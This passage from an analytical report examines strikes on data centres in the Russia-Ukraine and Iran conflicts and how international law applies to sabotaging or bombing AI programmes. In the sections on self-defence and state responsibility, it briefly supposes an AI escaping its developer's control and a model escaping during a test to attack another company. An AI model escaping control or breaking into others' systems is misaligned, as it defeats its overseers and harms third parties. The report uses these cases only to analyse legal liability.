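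This case counts somewhat against the idea that shared vulnerability will keep data centres safe, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect in their argument for MAIM. Russia's data centres were vulnerable and Ukraine was willing to strike deep inside Russia, yet Russia attacked first. However, the two countries were already bombing each other's power stations, refineries and warehouses, so attacking data centres added little to the overall risk. In peacetime, a first strike on a data centre might start a war, so leaders would have much more reason to hesitate.

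The case is more reassuring about the risk of nuclear escalation. Ukraine bombed data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, including one close to a nuclear power station, and Russia's known response was further conventional strikes. A US strike on China, or a Chinese strike on the US, would be different because neither country has spent years getting used to the other's attacks.

### Data abroad and data at home

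Ukraine also kept its government data at home until February 2022, when its parliament changed the law, about a week before Russia's invasion, to let public bodies use foreign clouds. Within months the government moved its core systems to American providers, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same. Some of the data is on servers in allied European countries, according to the Associated Press. Russia can still interrupt Ukrainians' access to their data, but it can't destroy the data without attacking a country outside the war, in many cases a member of NATO.

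In Russia, by contrast, laws requiring personal data to be kept in the country, combined with Western sanctions, gave Yandex and a few other companies a captive market. An outage at any of them could affect most of the economy. None of the five sites in the table was in Moscow itself, so Russia's problem was its dependence on these companies as well as its geography.

The Russian state may be better protected than Russian business. Only about 5% of the public-sector domains that the Digital Economic Security Lab examined depended directly on Yandex for email or delivering their web pages. The lab doesn't know where the state's most important systems run, and some may depend on Yandex through intermediaries.

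Ukraine's solution also leaves it dependent on the goodwill of the American companies whose servers hold its records, and of the American government. Ukraine accepted that risk because Russian missiles were the more immediate danger. Russia would find it hard to copy the arrangement, since its allies have fewer large cloud services. According to Tom's Hardware, even China could not help much, because connecting Russian services to China's closed internet would be complex and slow.

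### Protecting what was left

Two days after the attack of 23 September, Zelensky said that Ukraine would better protect its data centres and other communications infrastructure. The government did not publish details. Much of Ukraine's protection was already in place abroad.

Russia's digital development minister said on 12 October that he was discussing the protection of data centres with the Defence Ministry. Two days later Putin met officials and Sberbank's chief executive to talk about information security, though the Kremlin denied that the meeting was connected to the drone strikes. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia does not have enough air defence for such a large country. Russian data centre operators are reportedly buying their own anti-drone equipment. The governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region in Siberia, proposed putting data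 centres in disused open-pit mines.

Yandex is protecting its computers mainly by spreading them out. Its supercomputers can work independently, so separating them doesn't slow them down, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva in *«Яндекс» объявил о перевозке своих суперкомпьютеров в новые места*. The company is also spreading its cloud over more sites in different regions. It has turned on backups by default for new virtual machines, the rented computers that most cloud customers use, and opened a new zone at an undisclosed location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The new zone offers only some of the usual services for now.

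Other companies are looking abroad. UNITED24 Media, citing Kommersant, reports that demand for data centres in Kazakhstan has risen sharply and that some companies have already begun to move. Most want a backup site rather than a new location for their main systems, which also makes it easier to comply with the rules on personal data. The Russian government is also considering AI data centres in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to the Russian news outlet RBC. Ukraine could then strike those data centres only by attacking a third country, though Iran's strikes on American companies in the Gulf show that this doesn't always deter an attacker.

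Companies that stay in Russia will struggle to find space. Customers already use almost 90% of the country's cloud resources, according to Kommersant's sources, and Putin has ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state. If operators fully comply, almost no capacity will be left for companies that lose their servers in another attack.

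## What the law says about attacking an AI programme

No treaty mentions training runs, so lawyers must apply rules that governments wrote for armies, weapons and territory. In peacetime, a state needs a special justification for almost any destructive act against another country's AI programme. In war, it may attack a data centre that gives enough support to the enemy's armed forces, but it must limit the harm to civilians who depend on it.

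### Ruining a training run in peacetime

Consider the invented countries Arland and Beland again. Suppose Arland's army secretly corrupts a training run at a company in Beland, and the company finds out only after releasing the model. It has to repeat the run, which takes 90 days and costs $500 million. The attack breaks no machines and hurts nobody.

The Tallinn Manual is the most detailed attempt to apply existing law to such cases. About 20 experts, directed by the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, wrote it at the invitation of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The first edition appeared in 2013 and a longer one in 2017. The Manual is not binding on governments, but officials use it widely, partly because it records where the experts disagreed.

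The Manual judges whether a cyber operation is a use of force much as many governments do, by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. For operations that cause no injury or damage, the experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh, especially the severity of the effects. Arland's operation caused only financial loss, and states have not traditionally treated economic harm as force. In 2019, France and the Netherlands both said they would not rule out treating a cyber operation as force even if it caused no physical damage. But the Dutch had very serious economic effects in mind, and a $500 million loss to one company is probably far too small to qualify.

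Stuxnet was different because it broke centrifuges. The Manual's experts agreed that it was a use of force, though some other lawyers doubt this. They split over whether the damage was serious enough to make it an armed attack as well, which would have allowed Iran to respond with force in self-defence. Experts would probably split the same way if malware physically destroyed thousands of AI chips.

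Beland could instead complain that Arland had breached its sovereignty. The experts agreed that a remote operation breaches sovereignty if it causes physical damage, or if it stops machines working so that the owner has to repair or replace parts. They could not agree on whether an operation that only changes or deletes data, like the one against Beland's company, is also a breach.

Governments also disagree. France regards any cyberattack by a state on French systems as a breach of its sovereignty, and the African Union said in 2024 that even unauthorised access is unlawful. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, only the older ban on coercive intervention. The US Defense Department took a similar view in 2020. So Arland broke the law on the French view, but on the British view only if it was trying to coerce Beland's government. A government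 that wants to sabotage its rivals' training runs has a reason to favour the British view, but it would then find it harder to object when a rival sabotaged its own.

The law is clearer if a state sends someone into the target country to carry out the operation. Most of the experts thought that a state breaches another country's sovereignty when its agents carry out a cyber operation there. The Dutch agent who reportedly installed Stuxnet at Natanz would be an example.

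Whose sovereignty an attack breaches also depends on where the machines are. If the company had rented its computers in Malaysia, Arland would have breached Malaysia's sovereignty, if anyone's, even though the company from Beland suffered the loss.

Killing an AI engineer in peacetime is illegal. Under human rights law, a state's agents may kill only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, and an engineer who might build something dangerous in two years does not pose such a threat. A killing abroad also breaches the sovereignty of the country where it happens. The same reasoning applies to the assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, whoever carried them out.

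### Self-defence against a project that has attacked nobody

A state that wants to bomb a foreign AI project will almost certainly claim self-defence and have to argue that it faces an imminent attack. The traditional test of imminence comes from a dispute in the 1830s and 1840s over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed because rebels in Canada were using it. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The state also has to show that force is necessary, meaning that diplomacy or sanctions would not be enough, and that it uses no more force than it needs to end the threat.

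The United States has argued since 2002 that judgments about whether an attack is imminent have to take account of weapons that give little warning. In 2017 Britain's attorney general endorsed a list of factors for judging imminence, including how probable an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether the defender will have another chance to prevent it. Most of the Tallinn experts similarly accepted that a state may act in its last window of opportunity against an enemy clearly committed to attacking.

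A government that fears superintelligence would rely heavily on the argument that a state may strike when it has its last chance to defend itself, since it might be helpless once its rival had a working system. But even this wider reading of self-defence requires an enemy that intends to attack. Suppose diplomacy has failed and Arland learns that Beland's generals plan to use a new model to disable Arland's nuclear weapons three weeks after training ends. Some governments would then accept a strike on the data centre. Few would accept one if Arland knew only that the model could be used this way.

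Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for superintelligence is itself an act of aggression, but this has little support in existing law. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, except rules the state has accepted. If building missiles does not count as an attack, training a model presumably does not either. Governments could change this by treaty, but no existing law would allow a state to bomb a data centre on these grounds.

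A state would have an even weaker claim to self-defence if it attacked an AI programme because it feared the developer would lose control of its AI. A system that escaped its developer's control might kill far more people than an army could, but the accident would not be an armed attack by the developer's government.

States have reacted inconsistently to preventive strikes on nuclear sites. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. In June 2025 the United States told the Council that it had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in collective self-defence of Israel. G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while many other governments condemned the attacks. This suggests that some Western governments have become more tolerant of such strikes. However,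 Iran and Israel had already exchanged missile fire in 2024, so the 2025 strikes are a poor precedent for bombing an AI company in a country at peace.

The UN Security Council could make an attack on an AI programme lawful even if no armed attack had taken place, because the UN Charter lets it authorise force against a threat to peace. Its authorisation would be the safest legal basis for stopping a dangerous AI project. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so the Council could authorise force only against a country that none of them wanted to protect. A treaty like the one MIRI drafted would be a weaker basis, because its members could at most consent to attacks on their own territory.

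### Necessity and countermeasures

A state can also plead necessity, admitting that it broke an obligation but arguing that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it could reach the coast. The UN's International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity. A state can plead necessity even if nobody has threatened it, so the plea suits the fear of uncontrolled AI better than self-defence does.

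In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could argue that this danger meets the test. But the court also said that the danger must be established, not just possible, and experts disagree too much about AI for a judge to find that it has been.

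A state also can't plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, which would be a problem for the United States or China while their own companies are racing to build the same thing. The plea can't excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law either, and most lawyers think these include the ban on aggressive force. At most, necessity might excuse a cyber operation that falls short of force.

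Countermeasures are less promising, because they must respond to a breach of international law, and no rule currently forbids a country to let its companies build superintelligence. A treaty could create such a rule for its members. Even then, countermeasures could not involve force, and a state would normally have to call on the other side to stop before taking them. That demand would make sabotage much less secret, although Britain and the United States say that advance notice is not always necessary in cyber operations.

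### What counts as a military objective

Once two states are at war, they may attack only military objectives. Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

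Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain have joined the protocol, but the United States and Iran have not ratified it. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the Geneva Conventions, regards the definition as customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, so the missing ratifications matter little for the definition.

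If a data centre runs a bank's payments, a public chatbot and software that helps an army choose its targets, the targeting software would probably make it a military objective, but the other two uses would not. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) states that such targeting systems, including America's Maven and Israel's Lavender, need large cloud servers to sort through intelligence, images and social media posts. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Software that useful to an army clearly contributes to military action, whereas storing only the army's canteen menus would contribute too little.

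The attacker then has to decide which part of the site is the objective. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that a data centre's buildings and power equipment, its servers, and its data are separate objects that each need their own assessment. If the army rents one identifiable hall, the attacker may have to aim only at that hall. Cloud companies often make this impossible by running military and civilian data on the same machines and separating them by software. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, warns that an attacker could then argue that all the shared hardware contributes to military action.

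The army's backups affect the other half of the test. If the army can move its software to another site within minutes, destroying this one may gain the attacker almost nothing. The bank might have no such backup, so an attack could harm it badly while barely affecting the army.

The legal case for attacking a training run is usually weaker than the case for attacking a finished military system. "Purpose" covers intended future use, so an attacker could cite a plan to put the model into weapons. But the attack must offer a definite military advantage, and a general hope that the enemy will have worse AI in a year's time doesn't meet that requirement.

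A company's military contracts don't make all its property a lawful target. The Intercept (2026) asked whether technology companies' servers are "fair game" for bombing now that the companies work so closely with armed forces. Schmitt answers in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (July 2026) that the attacker has to assess each object separately. For example, Amazon's military work in one building would not justify bombing another.

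### Are model weights an object?

In wartime, many of the rules that protect civilian property apply only to "attacks" on "objects", so they may not cover a hacker who deletes a company's model weights. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that data are not an object because nobody can see or touch them. Most also thought that disabling a machine counts as an attack if the repair requires new physical parts, though some would include cases that only require reinstalling software. The ICRC reads both terms more broadly, because deleting essential civilian data can do as much harm as destroying property.

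The protocol doesn't settle this. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) points out that the protocol defines civilian objects only as objects that are not military objectives. The question matters in practice in Ukraine, where Russian hackers have used more than 15 kinds of malware designed to destroy data and systems.

The majority's view would allow a state at war to delete the weights of a purely civilian chatbot but not to bomb the building that held them. This distinction seems hard to defend when the weights may have cost more than the building. The broader view is more sensible, but many governments have not adopted it.

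### Russia's and Ukraine's justifications

Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence used the Kyiv data centre it hit in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Ukraine's foreign minister replied that the country's digital infrastructure was civilian and carried missile warnings that save lives. Both claims could be true, because a data centre can serve an intelligence agency and a warning system at the same time.

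Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026) quotes a retired Russian colonel, Rustem Klupov, who says the strikes interrupt communications between command posts and front-line units. If that is true of a particular site, striking it gives a proper military advantage. Klupov also expects the strikes to change Ukraine's approach to negotiations. According to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, Schmitt rules this out as a justification. He accepts only military gains, not economic or psychological ones or general pressure to give up the war.

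Ukraine's public explanation is weaker in this respect, because its officials mostly presented the strikes on Yandex as retaliation. Politico reported that the strikes were also meant to disrupt military planning and communications, but that would help Ukraine only if it could show this purpose for each site.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by the two countries' attacks. ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, reported in November that Milanovic and Schmitt thought Ukraine's strikes might breach the law of war because Ukraine had not shown that the sites were in military use. That report is a poor guide to their overall view because it mentions only Ukraine's strikes, while the paper covers both countries' justifications.

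An attacker doesn't have to publish its intelligence, and a strike is judged on what its commanders reasonably believed when they ordered it, so a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the strike was unlawful. Another article from the Lieber Institute, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate*, cautions that outsiders seldom have all the information that commanders had. But the protocol requires an attacker to treat a normally civilian object as civilian if there is doubt about whether it has a military use.

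Politico interviewed two experts, whose comments appear in translation in Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, says there may be grounds to treat a data centre as a military objective if it is known to store military intelligence or run AI tools for military purposes. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says the attacks probably do violate the law. Ukraine would need to establish the kind of military use Mačák describes, and Jarnecki evidently doubts that it could. His doubt seems reasonable for the Yandex sites, given the public evidence.

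Ukraine might have an easier legal case if it could rely on a target's contribution to Russia's war economy. The United States holds that an object can be a military objective if it sustains a country's ability to fight, for example by earning the oil revenue that pays for weapons. Most other governments think this goes too far. The American view might cover Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that helps to finance Russia, but its data centre at Balakovo was unfinished and earning nothing. Under the usual test, Ukraine would have to show that Russia intended the site for military use.

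Russia has since made it harder to tell civilian sites from military ones. Putin's decree reserves a tenth of private data centres' capacity for the state and lets officials take it over within 24 hours, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*. Ukraine might argue that every private data centre in Russia now has a military purpose. That argument would be weak, because the state might use the capacity for tax records or pensions, but it would be stronger if the army started using the reserve.

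### How much civilian harm is too much?

An attack on a data centre that is a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. A strike that would disable the enemy's air defences during a major battle and injure a few guards is probably proportionate, but shutting down a hospital's records would be excessive if the strike only delayed an army's paperwork by a day.

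The attacker has to count deaths outside the building if it can foresee them. The September strike in Kyiv killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware. If an outage also stopped missile warnings and more people died as a result, those deaths would count too, provided Russia could have expected them. Harm from broken glucose monitors could count for the same reason. The Tallinn experts excluded mere inconvenience, so undelivered meals don't count. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker also has to count the loss of civilian servers inside a building it may lawfully attack.

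Cloud services make these effects harder to foresee. An attacker may know that an army uses a site but not which hospitals also depend on it. The law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to foresee such effects, but it doesn't require perfect knowledge. After the outages that followed the first Yandex strike, Ukraine could hardly claim not to know what another strike might do.

The attacker must also take precautions. It must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose the weapon and timing that will do least harm to civilians. If cutting off the army's connection for a day would give the same advantage as a missile, it should do that instead. It must also warn civilians who may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit. Iran named 18 companies the day before its threatened attacks of April 2026, but a warning doesn't make a civilian office a lawful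 target.

The defender must also, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas and protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once a war starts. A government that moved its army's AI tools out of the commercial cloud would do a lot to protect the cloud's other customers. But it would lose some of the low cost and spare capacity that attracted it to the cloud, which may be why few governments have moved out completely. An attacker must still obey the rules even if the defender ignores its duties.

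### Retaliation against civilian property

Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. The ban binds both Russia and Ukraine, so Russia's earlier strikes do not excuse an attack on the Yandex sites if they were civilian. If the sites were military objectives, Ukraine could strike them regardless of Russia's conduct.

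Iran has not ratified the protocol, and lawyers dispute whether customary law contains the same ban. Britain and the United States have both tried to keep some freedom to carry out reprisals. But even states that claim this right accept that they may use it only in response to a serious breach, after warning the other side and trying other remedies. The reprisal must also be proportionate and end when the breach ends. In July 2026 Iran said it had attacked Amazon's Bahrain site in retaliation for American airstrikes on a nuclear power plant. Even if those airstrikes were unlawful, Iran would have to explain why it responded to the United States by attacking civilian servers in Bahrain.

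Defenders of the ban on retaliating against civilians argue that both sides in a war usually believe the other broke the law first, so a right to retaliate would soon leave nobody protected. The ban may still seem unfair to a country whose own data centres are under attack.

### Data centres in countries outside the war

A state may not attack a neutral country's territory just because its enemy stores data there. Under a 1907 Hague convention, neutral territory is inviolable, and a neutral country must not let either side use it for military operations. But a neutral country need not stop companies from carrying messages for either side over public telegraph and telephone lines, as long as it treats both sides equally. A modern court might view a public cloud the same way. A server hall that a foreign army built for itself would be closer to the private military radio stations that the convention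 forbids.

Russia therefore probably could not lawfully attack Ukraine's records on servers in Poland or Germany, at least while those countries only provide storage. If a host country let Ukraine direct combat from its territory and refused to stop, Russia could argue that a limited response was lawful. The response would still have to satisfy the UN Charter's rules on force, and the host's allies might well join the war.

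The position of the Gulf states is less clear. They host American forces, and Just Security lists them among the parties to the conflict with Iran. On that view, neutrality no longer protects them, and the lawfulness of each Iranian strike depends on whether its target was a military objective and the attack was proportionate. But a state doesn't lose its right not to be attacked simply because it hosts a foreign base. Iran would also have to show that the UAE or Bahrain had taken part in an armed attack on it, for example by letting American aircraft bomb Iran from their territory. If it can't, its strikes were an unlawful use of force, even if every building it hit was a military objective.

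It is also unclear what Iran was aiming at in Bahrain in March, as Just Security notes in a separate analysis of the Gulf strikes. If Iran was aiming at a lawful target next door, the legality of the damage to Amazon would depend on proportionality.

### Why engineers are not targets

A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or protected people, causes that harm fairly directly, and is intended to help one side against the other. Designing or building weapons is normally too remote from the harm to count. So an engineer who trains a language model is protected, even if an army later uses the model. A contractor who sits with an army unit and uses AI to choose that night's targets loses protection while doing so.

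Running a data centre with both civilian and military users is somewhere in between. Staff who do routine work, such as replacing disks or repairing the cooling, should keep their protection from attack, because an army's ordinary suppliers don't lose theirs for similar help. Someone who keeps a targeting system running during a battle is a harder case.

A few lawyers would make an exception for people whose knowledge might decide a war. Some of the experts whom the ICRC consulted doubted that the usual rule should protect the scientists who built the atomic bomb, but the ICRC's guidance did not adopt the exception. A government that believed superintelligence would decide a war might make the same argument about a leading AI researcher. The exception would be dangerous, since governments often overestimate how important particular people are.

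An attack on a military objective can lawfully kill protected engineers inside it if the attack is proportionate. The attacker has to count their deaths as civilian harm, so it might have to strike at night, when fewer people are at work.

### Who answers for an attack?

A state is responsible for what its army and intelligence services do, even if they exceed their orders. To hold a state responsible for private hackers, the International Court of Justice requires proof that the state had effective control of the particular operation, so paying or training a group is not enough. A state also must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. If an American company's model escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese company, the United States would probably not be responsible for the break-in, but it might be if it knew about the attack and did nothing.

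Countries that are attacked rarely get compensation. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1986 it ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations, but the United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 without being paid. Iran doesn't appear to have sued anyone over Stuxnet, and no international court is known to have held a state responsible for a cyber operation. Iraq paid about $52 billion for invading Kuwait, but only after it lost the war and the Security Council ordered it to set aside part of its oil revenue.

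Individuals, including commanders and the people who carry out their orders, can be criminally liable for war crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a crime to deliberately attack civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive", in the words Meduza quotes. The word "clearly" makes the second crime harder to prove than a breach of the ordinary rule on proportionality. If the target were a data centre, a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew about its customers, and usually only the commander's government would have the records.

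The closest precedent is the set of arrest warrants the ICC issued in 2024 for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's electricity infrastructure. The four include the chief of the general staff and the commander of long-range aviation. Prosecutors could probably use the same approach for strikes on data centres. But Russia does not recognise the court, and none of the four is in custody.

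Ukrainian commanders are even less likely to face the ICC. Ukraine joined the court in 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. The court can't normally deal with Iran's strikes either, because Iran, the UAE and Bahrain have not joined it. National courts could still prosecute, but they would first need a suspect in custody. In 2020 American prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over cyberattacks including NotPetya, malware that did billions of dollars of damage worldwide, but none has stood trial.
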